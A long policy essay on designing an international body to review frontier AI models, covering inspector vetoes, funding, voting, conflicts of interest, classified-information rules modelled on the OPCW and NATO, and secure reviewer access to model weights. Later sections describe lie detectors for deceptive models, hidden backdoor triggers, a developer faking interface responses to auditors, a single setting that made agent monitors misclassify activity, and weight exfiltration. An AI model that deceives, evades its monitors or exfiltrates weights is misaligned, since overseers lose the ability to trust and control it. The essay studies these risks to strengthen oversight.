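The Chemical Weapons Convention limits when a state can reject inspectors. The OPCW sends its list of inspectors to each state in advance, and the state can reject names on it. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state cannot remove anyone from that team. It therefore has to object before it knows which site the inspectors will visit or what they suspect.

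A review body could also limit how many reviewers the host state may refuse. Suppose each of the seven states nominates six reviewers, for a pool of 42. With unlimited refusals, the host state could reject all six of a rival's nominees. If it may refuse only four people a year, at least two of the rival's nominees remain, and 38 reviewers are still available. Four refusals should be enough to cover real suspicions. If the host state suspects more than four people, it could bring its evidence to the overseer and ask for more refusals.

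### Who pays

Assessed contributions are compulsory payments that a formula divides among the member states, usually by national income. They are the most predictable source of funding and let the body refuse gifts, but the largest payer can threaten to withhold its share. The United Nations reduces this problem by capping each state's share of its regular budget at 22%. If the invented body costs $70 million a year, such a cap would lower the host state's payment from $31.5 million to $15.4 million. The other six states would then have to pay 13% each on average, and a reserve of $15.4 million would cover the shortfall if the host paid nothing for a year.

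A cap on each state's share of the budget is not enough by itself to keep a body independent. In 2002 the United States, which paid 22% of the OPCW's budget, threatened to withhold its money unless the director-general, José Bustani, left. It accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said the United States was angry about an effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have meant inspections there while the United States was considering war. In April, 48 states voted to dismiss him, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but Bustani did not return to the post.

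Those 48 votes came from only about a third of the members. A rule requiring two-thirds of all members, rather than of those voting, would have kept Bustani in office. A single long term without reappointment would also help, since the director would have less reason to please anyone.

Charging AI companies makes those that create the risk pay for the review. An annual levy on every company above a size threshold is better than a fee for each review, because the company owes the same amount whether the report is good or bad. If the body charged for each review, it would earn more by reviewing more models and might avoid upsetting a regular customer.

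Voluntary contributions are the fastest money to raise, and a new body may have no other money in its first year. But donors often attach conditions. If one state offers $5 million to study a rival's models and nobody offers money to study that state's own, the donor has in effect chosen which models the body reviews. Member states could allow voluntary contributions for equipment and training, but not for individual reviews.

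### Consensus or majority

Under consensus, a decision fails if any member objects. This reassures states that are nervous about joining, and a unanimous restriction would be hard to dismiss as a plot against one company. But consensus also gives the host state a veto over every review of its own companies. With simple majority voting, four of the seven states could open a review over the host's objection, but they could also combine to keep a competitor's model off the market.

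Different decisions need different voting rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes an inspection easy to start. A challenge inspection requested by one state goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Under the same rule, a body of seven would need six votes to stop a review, so any two states could ensure that the review went ahead. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so states had little practice with this rule.

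Restricting a model should be harder, because a wrong decision could cost its owner billions. The hypothetical body might require five of seven votes and a signed finding of danger from the experts. The host state would then need two allies to block a restriction, and rival states could not ban a harmless model just by outvoting its owner's government.

### Reviewers who come from AI companies

Most people who know how to test frontier models learned at the companies that build them. In an early account of its staff, AISI listed more than 30 technical employees, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such recruits know where a company might hide a weakness, but they may also own shares in that company or hope to return to it.

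*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between the industry and audit work, and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. A long wait before joining would harm recruitment most, because knowledge of how companies train their models quickly goes out of date. The body would do better to hire people from the industry at once, make them sell their shares, and keep them away from their former employer's models for two years. It could bar departing reviewers for one year from working for any company whose model they had examined. It should pay them during that year, or few good people will accept the job.

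Institutions can have conflicts of interest too. AISI has entered research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and carried out a joint study with Anthropic. It learns things from this work that it could not learn from outside the companies. But an institute that needs a company's cooperation for its research could lose it by writing a harsh report, so a review body should publish such agreements and assign the joint work to staff who do not review that company's models.

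### Auditors that companies hire

Companies could instead hire private auditors, as they do for their accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to do so in a September 2026 accord with the White House, which had no deadlines until early December. As Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), each company is now to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for its safety controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

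Brundage and colleagues propose a much stricter kind of audit. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims using non-public information, such as model internals, training records and staff interviews. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, so they would have covered the agent in the Medicare breach. Each report would give one of four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, and at the highest the auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible.

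Companies choose and pay their own auditors, which weakens the auditors' independence. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen received $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that Congress created after Enron's collapse.

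The case for private auditors is that governments may lack the expertise and speed to do all this work. They also do not work for an intelligence agency that might want the model's abilities. However, the proposed supervisor would need government approval for its standards, so the host state would regain some influence.

Government testers do not need the company's money, but they are not guaranteed access to its models. The US government tests models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI under agreements with the companies, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) called for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside independent third-party assessment. Microsoft also wants states to recognise each other's assessments where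 requirements and methods are equivalent. Microsoft would benefit because one accepted test is cheaper for a company than many, but the member states would save money too.

| Who reviews | Conflict of interest removed | Conflict of interest left |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor that the company hires | The reviewer does not work for a government | The company chooses and pays the reviewer |
| Agency of the host state | The company neither chooses nor pays the reviewer | The government may favour its own company or want the model's abilities |
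| Agency of another state, such as AISI | The reviewer answers to neither the company nor the host state | The reviewer serves its own government and needs the goodwill of both |
| Auditor that a shared review body appoints, with the company paying a levy | The company pays but does not choose, and no single government gives orders | The host state can still obstruct access, and member states may trade votes |

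The last arrangement seems the most promising when the review body lacks its own staff. Joint testing by national institutes is another way to share the work. In either case, the review body should own the report so that a company cannot suppress unfavorable findings.

### Signs that independence has failed

Governments and companies rarely put improper pressure in writing, so an overseer has to look for patterns. These would justify an inquiry:

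- A holder gives early access after favourable reports and delays it after critical ones. Fixed dates for access would make this easier to spot.
- Most reviewers on a team come from one state, for example eight out of twelve, or the host state keeps refusing nominees from the same country.
- Reviewers disagree along national lines about technical results, such as whether a model completed a hacking task.
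- Serious findings in the reviewers' drafts become milder in the final report, and nobody has recorded new evidence or a reason for the change.
- A large contributor pays late after an unwelcome finding, or the director leaves early after a dispute with one.
- Reviewers regularly take jobs with companies whose models they recently cleared.
- The body reviews models from some member states often and from others never, although their companies build models of similar ability.

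## Handling secrets that belong to different states

Even an independent review body works mostly with other people's secrets. In the invented case, the weights belong to the company. One member state sent an intelligence report that a criminal group is trying to get the dataset. Another contributed virology questions for the tests, and the host state supplied records of past break-ins at the company. These governments will send more material only if they trust the body and the other members to protect it.

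### From arrival to destruction

The intelligence report would go through roughly these stages:

1. **Marking.** The supplying state marks the report with its own level, say Secret, and notes who may read it and when the marking ends.
2. **Translation.** The body's registry, the office that controls classified papers, looks up the matching level in an agreed table and adds it. The original marking stays on the page.
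3. **Registration.** A clerk numbers the report and records the sender and the number of copies.
4. **Access.** The registry checks that each reader has the right clearance and a task that requires the report, then logs the date and time of reading.
5. **Storage.** The report stays in a locked room, or on a network with no connection to the internet.
6. **Reuse.** If a reviewer quotes the report in a draft, the draft takes at least the same level as the report.
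7. **Return or destruction.** After the review, the registry sends the report back or destroys it in front of a witness, and tells the supplier.

Reusing secret material in new documents causes the most trouble, because one Secret sentence can make a 60-page draft Secret. The usual remedy is to mark each paragraph separately, so that the registry can release the harmless ones. Destroying secret material is also harder than it used to be, because an electronic file may survive in a forgotten backup, while a witness can watch a clerk shred paper.

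### Clearances and markings in the EU and NATO

Allied states have gone furthest in joining their systems. NATO's members signed an agreement on the security of information in 1997, and the EU's member states signed a similar one in 2011. Members promise to protect each other's secrets at the matching national level and to get the supplier's consent before lowering a secret's classification or passing it to an outsider.

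Each organisation has four levels, from Restricted to Top Secret, and a table that matches them to national ones. The match is not always exact. Britain abolished its Confidential level in 2014, so its officials protect foreign Confidential papers as Secret. The United States has no Restricted level and treats foreign Restricted papers as a special kind of Confidential. Rounding up is the safe choice for the recipient, but it can raise the classification of information as it passes between states. If a British analyst quotes a German Confidential paper in a Secret report and sends the report to Berlin, the German information may return classified one level higher.

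An official's home state does the vetting for both organisations and issues a certificate showing the highest classification the official may see and an expiry date. Under the EU Council's rules, the state must renew a Top Secret clearance at least every five years, and a Secret or Confidential one at least every ten. The organisation checks the certificate, briefs the official and decides what they need to know. Officials can see Restricted papers without a clearance if they have been briefed and have a need to know.

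To recognise each other's clearances, the seven states in the invented case would need either 21 bilateral agreements or one agreement that all seven sign. The single agreement is much simpler, but it exposes every member to the least careful vetting among them. Herman Simm, who ran the protection of NATO secrets at Estonia's defence ministry, had a valid clearance while he was spying for Russia. An Estonian court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison in 2009.

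An agreement between two organisations to share secrets can also exclude some of their members. The EU and NATO agreed in 2003 to exchange classified information, but NATO's information could go only to EU members that belonged to NATO or had a security agreement with it. Cyprus joined the EU the next year and met neither condition, so the EU could not show NATO papers to all its members. A review body would have the same difficulty if six of its members were allies and the seventh was not.

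### How the OPCW protects secrets among rivals

The OPCW's 193 member states include the United States, Russia, Ukraine, China and Iran, so it can't rely on its members to trust each other's security services. That makes it a better guide for a review body that includes rivals.

Its basic rules are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The organisation may require only the minimum information it needs. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General judges that disclosure could cause damage. The detailed policy, which the OPCW (2017) last revised nine years ago, has three levels:

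- **OPCW Restricted**, if disclosure would be "prejudicial" to the convention, a state or a company.
- **OPCW Protected**, if disclosure may cause them "substantial damage".
- **OPCW Highly Protected**, if disclosure would cause them "serious damage".

The three levels have different names from national ones to avoid confusion, and each state protects the papers as it would protect comparable secrets of its own. The definitions give little guidance on where "substantial" ends and "serious" begins. The policy lists states' yearly declarations as an example at all three levels, so in practice each state decides which level applies to its declaration.

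The OPCW sets its own rules for staff access to secrets rather than depending on states to recognise each other's clearances. Each job description sets out which confidential information the post requires. Staff sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave, but their duty not to disclose secrets has no end date. The organisation must notify a state at least 30 days before an employee gets access to secrets about that state. An AI review might be over in 30 days, so a review body would have to give this notice when it hires people. In the invented case, it would notify all seven governments about the whole pool of 42 reviewers before any review began.

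The OPCW keeps registers of who has had access to each confidential item and when. Wherever possible, its files on a chemical plant use a code instead of the plant's name. Before anyone copies a Highly Protected document, a senior employee other than the person copying it must normally consent, and each copy is numbered.

The most useful part of the policy for an AI review body is that a document's level determines how carefully people must handle it, but not who may see it. All states routinely receive the data they need to be sure of each other's compliance, whatever its level. A state therefore can't hide its declaration from rivals by marking it Highly Protected. A review body's mandate could likewise guarantee that all seven governments receive the finding on each model, whatever the finding's level.

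During inspections, the OPCW uses managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The host may point out equipment or papers that it considers sensitive and irrelevant. In a challenge inspection, the host may cover equipment, log off computers, or ask inspectors to choose a fixed number of buildings to enter instead of entering them all. Inspectors may have to change clothes or leave instruments behind, because dust on a filter can reveal an industrial process. They may not record irrelevant secrets that they come across by accident. The most sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant.

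A host could misuse these protections to hide a violation, so it must demonstrate compliance by other means. It also can't keep a fact out of the preliminary findings if the inspectors still maintain after full consultation that it is relevant. A review body should copy this rule, because a company can call almost anything about its model a trade secret.

### Breaches and the Confidentiality Commission

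The OPCW counts any unauthorised disclosure as a breach, whatever the intention or the result. Careless handling that creates a clear risk is also a violation, even if nothing leaks. The Director-General must investigate whenever a state alleges a breach, and must report on progress if the investigation takes longer than three months. Those directly involved get the full final report, and any member state can request an edited version.

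The Director-General can discipline staff who breach confidentiality, or bar former staff from working for the organisation again and cancel some of their benefits. In a serious case, the Director-General can also waive a person's immunity so that a national court can try them. The organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff. AI companies would probably object to that, but a body with a $70 million budget could not compensate anyone for the loss of a frontier model even if it were liable.

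The OPCW's Director-General is responsible for protecting the secrets and also investigates their loss, which is an obvious weakness. The convention therefore provides a Confidentiality Commission for disputes between a state and the organisation. Under OPCW rules, states nominate its 20 members, but the members serve in a personal capacity. The list for 2023 to 2025 included a Russian and a Ukrainian. The commission tries mediation first, and if that fails it writes a non-binding report. It can issue a binding decision only in a dispute between two states that have both agreed to accept one.

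In its first report, in 1997, the OPCW commission asked for the Permanent Court of Arbitration to run its registry, because it feared that using the organisation's own legal office would look like a conflict of interest. The member states told the OPCW council to negotiate such an arrangement.

As far as is publicly known, the OPCW's confidentiality commission has never settled a real dispute, even though documents from the organisation's inquiry into an attack in Douma, Syria, leaked in 2019. At their 2016 meeting, its members rehearsed what they would do if a state asked them to intervene (OPCW, 2016), and they later ran another simulation (OPCW, 2018). The commission's design is sensible, but nobody knows whether a powerful state would accept an unwelcome report from it.

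### Examining the secret where it is

If a review body examines a state's secret material on the state's own premises and takes nothing away, it holds no copy that could leak. The IAEA has applied this idea to nuclear plants since the early 1970s. Its *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153, is the standard text for inspection agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons. If a state regards some of a plant's design information as particularly sensitive, it can ask the IAEA to examine that information on the state's premises. The state then doesn't have to send the information to the agency, provided that it remains available on those premises for "ready further examination".

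For an AI model, the rule would keep the weights on the holder's computers, and the reviewers would travel there. This would avoid the greatest risk to the secret, which is a second copy of the 1-terabyte file in another country. It would probably also make host states much more willing to join.

The condition about further examination is harder to meet for a model than for a building. An inspector who returns to a plant can compare the drawings with the pipes, but a company could quietly retrain its model between visits. Reviewers can detect this with a cryptographic hash, a short number that a program calculates from the whole file. A common type is 32 bytes long, and changing any one of the trillion parameters would almost certainly produce a different hash. The reviewers could take the hash home without learning anything useful about the weights. A match on the next visit would show that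 the file was the same, but not that the company's customers were using it.

The mandate would also have to require the company to store the exact version that the reviewers examined, perhaps for five years, which would cost very little.

Examining a model or dataset on its holder's premises protects the holder's secrets but puts everyone else's at risk. The reviewers would have to bring in the virology questions that another state had contributed, and the company's machines could record them. The OPCW's rules for outgoing material would make this worse, because material that the inspected state considers confidential may leave the site only if that state consents or has received a copy. The host could therefore end up with copies of the reviewers' notes. For an AI review, limiting the size of what leaves might be enough. Five pages of plain text take up about 10 kilobytes, or one hundred-millionth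 the size of the model's weights, so the host could let them out without reading them closely.

Nuclear inspection also has a stricter form of protection. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat describe how a state can ask the IAEA to treat a commercially sensitive part of a plant as a "black box", which routine inspections normally leave out. Inspectors can still detect a problem by checking whether the amount of nuclear material going in matches the amount coming out.

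The nearest equivalent for a model is to let reviewers send questions and read answers without seeing the weights. But a model has no quantity that must balance, so even a thousand harmless answers do not rule out a dangerous answer to the next question. The black box was not always enough in nuclear inspection either. Inspectors outside the halls where centrifuges enrich uranium could not be sure that the plant was not making weapons-grade material, so in 1983 a group of states with centrifuge technology agreed to let inspectors enter those halls at short notice.

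### When a finding needs three consents

Originator control works well for a single document from a single state, but badly for a report that combines several states' secrets. Suppose the reviewers in the invented case conclude that the criminal group could use the model and the dataset to make a virus more contagious, and that the company's security would not keep the group out. The reviewers would need three consents to share this finding with the other four governments, because the finding draws on the intelligence report, the virology questions and the records of break-ins.

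If each of the three suppliers agrees 90% of the time, and they decide independently, all three will agree about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each agrees 80% of the time, the figure drops to 51%. If the material comes from all seven states and each agrees 90% of the time, all seven will agree about 48% of the time. These figures are rough because real decisions are not independent; three allies may distrust the same rival, for example. The body also has to wait for the slowest supplier.

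If each supplier chooses who can read its information, the members may receive different versions of the same report. A government that reads that the model is dangerous, but doesn't see the paragraph on security, might demand a ban, while a government with the full text might demand only better security.

The OPCW applies originator control strictly. It can't lower the marking on a state's information without that state's written consent, even when the information appears in one of the OPCW's own documents. It also needs a state's written consent to declassify its own work if the work refers to that state in a way that affected the marking. A review body should not copy the second requirement. Every finding about a model refers in some way to the host state, so that state could veto the declassification of results that the reviewers had produced entirely on their own.

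The mandate could reduce the problem in several ways:

- **Consent on delivery.** Each supplier lists the permitted readers when it hands over the material, before it knows whether the finding will embarrass it.
- **A deadline.** If a supplier doesn't answer a request within ten working days, the body may share the finding with the other member governments. A refusal must give reasons to the overseer.
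- **A source-free version.** The author writes the conclusion so that it does not reveal where the information came from. Intelligence services do this routinely.
- **Reproduction.** The reviewers repeat the result with their own tests, and the new evidence belongs to the review body.

Reproduction is the best of these measures for questions about what a model can do, because all seven governments can then read the same evidence. It doesn't work for the intelligence report, since reviewers can't run a test to find out what a criminal group is planning. The body could use such reports to open a review but not to justify its decision. The deadline is the riskiest measure, because a nervous intelligence service might respond by sending nothing. Without a deadline, though, a government can block a finding, or keep secrets from overseers and parliaments, by not replying.

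### A classification table for the invented review

Agreeing on a table of secrecy levels in advance saves the body from arguing about them during a review, when every government already knows whom secrecy would help. The table below uses three levels. "Limited" information needs ordinary office security, and all seven governments may read it. "Protected" information goes only to named readers, and the registry logs each of them. "Sealed" information stays where it is, and nobody may copy it without the overseer's permission. As at the OPCW, governments keep their right to the finding at every level.

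| Information | Default level | Expiry | Who may lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the review | Limited | 14 days after the holder receives notice | The director |
| Trigger | Public for a compute threshold, protected for intelligence | Two years, renewable with written reasons | The state that supplied the intelligence |
| Weights | Sealed | No date, but ends if the holder lawfully publishes them | The holder, with the body's agreement if the body has restricted the model |
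| Test questions | Protected, or sealed if the answers are hazardous | When reviewers stop using them; for hazardous ones, a check every five years instead | The experts who wrote them, or the state that contributed them |
| Scores | Protected | 90 days after the decision | The director, after hearing the holder |
| Reasoning | Protected, with a marking on each paragraph | Five years | The director, or the supplying state for paragraphs that contain its secrets |
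| Decision | Public | None needed | Only a vote of five of the seven states can delay publication, by up to 30 days |

Under the OPCW's policy, a marking lasts indefinitely unless the supplying state gives an end date. Most markings in this table expire automatically, so anyone who wants to keep material secret for longer has to ask. The EU Council's rules fall between the two: authors should give an end date where possible, and the Council's secretariat reviews its own classified papers at least every five years.

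The dates differ because some secrets need protection for longer than others. A test of hacking skill may be useless within a year, once most models pass it, while a method for making a virus more contagious stays dangerous for decades. Scores stay protected for 90 days so the company has time to fix any weakness the scores reveal.

The weights are the hardest case. An old model can still be dangerous after better ones appear. But once anyone can download an equally capable model, keeping the weights secret protects only the company's commercial interests, which the holder can protect under ordinary trade secret law.

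### Over-classification and other failures

Officials most often err by classifying too much information, at too high a level and for too long. They may lose their jobs if a paper they marked too low leaks, but they risk nothing by marking one too high. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior security official at the Pentagon, told a congressional subcommittee that perhaps half of all classified information was over-classified. Her estimate was informal, but she had no reason to exaggerate.

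Markings also tend to rise under the OPCW's policy. Inspectors treat unmarked sensitive information as Highly Protected until the state specifies otherwise, and new documents normally take at least the highest level of their sources. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but together they raise markings automatically, while lowering one requires a person to ask and a state to reply in writing. The OPCW's *Section M* (2008), a guide for states that submit declarations, repeats the criteria for choosing a level, but states still make the final decision.

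An overseer can measure over-classification by taking a random sample of documents, hiding their markings and asking a second official to mark them again. If the second official chose a lower level for 20 out of 50, the estimated rate would be 40%, give or take about 14 percentage points. Some of these differences may reflect disagreement between the two officials rather than over-classification, so the overseer should also look at the reasons for the markings. It is a bad sign if the contested documents mostly concern the body's own delays, costs or mistakes.

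Readers can help correct markings if they are allowed to challenge them without harming their careers. The United States has such a procedure, and its appeals panel has released all or part of most documents brought to it. People probably appeal against the weakest markings, so this doesn't show that most American secrets are unnecessary.

Governments also mishandle secrets that they receive. OPCW (2025), the organisation's report on its work in 2024, recorded 10 errors by member states in handling confidential information, down from 25 a year earlier. The count includes only errors that somebody noticed, but the drop followed training at regional meetings, which suggests that many errors came from ignorance and were easy to correct. By the end of 2024, only 66 of the 193 states had active users on the organisation's secure system for exchanging information. A body with seven members could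 make using such a system a condition of membership.

Physical security can also take years to improve. Someone broke into the OPCW's main building in December 2021. Three years later, the OPCW had rebuilt its entrance lobby but still needed €6 million for work that included new gates and a new fence. A review body that plans to hold hazardous records should have its secure rooms ready before it receives any.

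Access lists also grow, because people who change jobs tend to keep their old permissions. The registry can compare its log with the current task list every month. If a reviewer on the hacking tests has opened the virology questions, someone should ask why. If a person has not opened a file for six months, the registry should remove their access to it.

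## Giving reviewers access to model weights without losing them

Reviewers can learn a lot about a model without a copy of its weights. They can ask it questions, train it further or watch the calculations inside it while the weights stay on the company's computers. Closer access lets them find problems they would otherwise miss, but it also exposes more to a dishonest reviewer or a hacker who steals a reviewer's password. The seven states in the invented case have to decide how much access to give their reviewers and in whose building they should work.

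### What each form of access reveals

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access by what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they have. It uses the common terms "black-box" for seeing only questions and answers, "grey-box" for also seeing some of the model's internals, and "white-box" for seeing all of them. For a review body, this gives roughly five forms of access.

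The most limited form of access is an interface for sending questions and reading answers. It should include a version of the model without refusals or filters, and the text of the model's reasoning, so that reviewers can tell whether the model is unable to answer or is withholding the answer. Reviewers can then confirm any dangerous ability that the model displays, but harmless answers don't prove that it has no others. Reviewers are also likely to miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, such as a secret phrase.

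With fine-tuning access, reviewers can also train the model further on their own examples. This shows what a customer or thief could bring out with modest effort, and gives a more reliable upper limit on the model's abilities. Companies can also show reviewers the probability that the model gave to each word. Suppose the model writes out a dangerous recipe once in 10,000 attempts. Reviewers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once, but if they already have the recipe, they can calculate its probability directly from the probabilities of its words. However, someone who analyses these probabilities can also learn about the model's size and design.

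Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes between a question and its answer. Reviewers can train a small program to look for signs of lying in them. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much this helps with four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. They scored each lie detector on how often it ranked a lie above an honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors given 3,000 sample conversations but no activations averaged 0.90. With activations from a single layer, detectors averaged 0.92 with 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000. Further layers added almost nothing on average, so a company might be able to show reviewers only a small part of the model.

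However, the detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. Even with full access and the most data, their average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. A review body won't know in advance how a model might lie, so it should treat a clean result from such a detector as weak evidence that the model is honest.

An interface also leaves reviewers dependent on the company's honesty. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different one. Detectors that saw only the model's final yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries they had, while access to activations helped considerably. The models were very small, so the numbers may not carry over to large ones, but a company that controls the interface could attempt the same substitution.

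Reviewers who have the full weights in the company's building can run their own software on them. They no longer have to trust the company's interface, and they can use methods that its designers did not foresee. But they can't learn from the weights how the company's staff use the model, or get a full account of its training data. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model by January 2026.

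Copying the weights to the review body's own facility prevents the company from watching the tests and lets reviewers repeat them a year later without asking permission. But it makes no new kind of test possible, and thieves could steal the second copy, so it seems justified only if the company or host state has obstructed earlier reviews.

Reviewers also need information and time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, outside evaluators had about one week with each of two Anthropic models. A week is long enough to run existing tests, but usually too short to design new ones or repeat those that fail.

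Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues combine all three aspects into access levels:

- **Level 1** gives evaluators black-box access, basic documents and at least 20 business days. It suits a minor update to an existing model.
- **Level 2** adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests. It suits a model with a large jump in ability, and the authors consider it clearly within companies' reach today.
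- **Level 3** adds full access to the model's internals, complete internal test reports and more than 20 business days. It suits a model whose release depends on the result.

A review body that can restrict a model would therefore need level 3, at least for the models it is considering restricting. The 30 days in the American executive order are only about 21 working days, which is barely enough. Extra documents can't replace access to the model, since a backdoor is very hard to find by asking questions, even for someone who has read all the training data.

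### Weak points in outside access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the security risks of each kind of access. The report was written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and draws on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in all. The ratings are mostly expert judgement because companies disclose few incidents. They cover private evaluators rather than inspectors sent by states, who may have stronger reasons to steal.

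The report gives its worst overall rating to permission to change a model's internals, including by fine-tuning. An intruder with that permission could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. A review body can avoid most of this danger by having reviewers alter a separate copy, which the company keeps on its own computers and deletes afterwards. Permission to read the internals carries a high risk of theft and of accidental exposure. Even permission to ask the model questions carries a medium risk of theft, because someone can train another model on the answers.

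Stolen passwords and access left open after an evaluation make all the other risks worse. In August 2025, Google reported that hackers had stolen digital access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases. The hackers used the tokens to take large amounts of data from those companies. A review body would be in the same position as Drift's supplier, since hackers who could not break into the AI company directly might try a reviewer's account instead.

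The remedies are standard measures such as physical security keys for logging in, permissions that expire automatically and regular searches for dormant accounts. Hurel and colleagues assign the technical controls to the developer, and most procedures and contract terms to the developer and evaluator jointly. Joint responsibility may work between two firms, but with seven governments involved, each could assume another was checking. The review body should name one official to close every account on the last day of a review.

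The review body also needs to decide how capable a thief it must stop. The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for which the US research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts. The report defines five security levels, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the most capable states even when the theft is their top priority. A thief will look for the weakest place that holds a copy, so if the company is at level 4 and the review body's facility is at level 2, sending the weights there lowers their protection to level 2.

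These levels need updating because RAND published them two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and attacks that once required a well-funded group may now be cheap. But RAND's observation that most work with weights does not require unrestricted read access to the whole file is still useful. A company can therefore keep the weights behind an interface that resists copying, and reviewers can do most of their work through it too.

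### Where to hold the review

The simplest secure place is a guarded room with no outside connections. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose that auditors use the kind of room in which intelligence staff read secret papers. Reviewers would hand over their phones at the door, the walls would block sound and radio signals, and armed guards would protect the building. Two leaks prompted the proposal. Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in 2023, a week after the company announced that it would share the model with researchers. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral leaked through an employee of a firm that had received a copy. In both cases the company had given outsiders the whole file, though neither leak came from an audit.

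A guarded room protects the weights well because the file is large. Someone photographing a screen that showed 5,000 characters at a time would need at least 200 million photographs to copy the 1-terabyte file. The room protects small secrets much less well, because a reviewer can memorise the model's general design or a step in making a virus, and guards cannot search for what someone has memorised. The room also slows reviewers down, though the proposal does not specify by how much.

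Reviewers could also be embedded at the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases. In March 2026, one person from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. Among other weaknesses, METR found that changing a single setting made these systems misclassify the agents' activity, so that the activity was much less likely to be monitored. This weakness was in Anthropic's infrastructure, so reviewers could not have found it by studying the weights.

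The second case shows that working on site does not guarantee reviewers access to a model. After the Hugging Face break-in, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report.

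Companies can protect themselves from embedded reviewers with escorts, lockable rooms and company-managed computers. Banks in the euro area similarly give the European Central Bank's inspectors a secured office and read-only access to relevant systems. The main drawback for a review body, as is usual on a holder's premises, is that the company's machines could record other states' secret questions.

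A secure enclave can keep the company and the reviewers from seeing each other's secrets. It is a part of a processor that encrypts what it holds in memory, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. A test would run roughly like this:

1. The company and the reviewers agree on a program that will run the test, and both inspect it.
2. The processor loads the program and issues a signed statement identifying it.
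3. The company sends the encrypted weights and the reviewers send their encrypted questions. Each side releases its decryption key to the processor only after checking the signed statement.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as a score.

Some leading AI chips already have such features. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues conclude that the tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale. All parties also have to be online at the same time, which is inconvenient.

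The inspection in step 1 matters because a malicious test program could hide pieces of the weights in its results. Keeping the results short limits how much can leak. If each test returns only yes or no, 10,000 tests can reveal at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, a negligible part of the file.

An enclave is only as trustworthy as its chip. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a state cannot rule out a hidden flaw in a chip from a country it distrusts. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) suggests a neutral data centre that the states build, inspect and guard together. The company would first publish a cryptographic commitment, a short string that identifies the exact model, like the hash of a file. It would then send the encrypted model to the centre, where a program would check it against the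 commitment and run the other states' secret tests, without revealing the model to any state or the tests to the company.

The centre could use the security features of existing AI chips, or the states could install devices in the company's network that make commitments about all the data passing through it. These devices can use older and simpler chips, which rivals could manufacture together or test more easily. Harack and colleagues think the devices might take only several months of focused work to build, but that many questions remain about using them at scale. They expect that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

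The seven states in the invented case could start sooner with a guarded room at the company, and add embedded reviewers to examine how its staff use the model. They would need the neutral centre mainly for tests they don't want the company to see. If all seven were close allies, a data centre in one of them might be enough, and they could save the cost of building another.

### Limiting how fast the weights can leave

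Model weights are much larger than most secrets. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, pointed out that a company might therefore protect them by limiting how much data can leave its servers. Even an attacker with full control of the servers could not then send the weights out in a reasonable time.

Stealing the hypothetical model's 1-terabyte file over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 13 minutes. If outgoing data were limited to 1 gigabyte a day, it would take 1,000 days, giving the company almost three years to notice.

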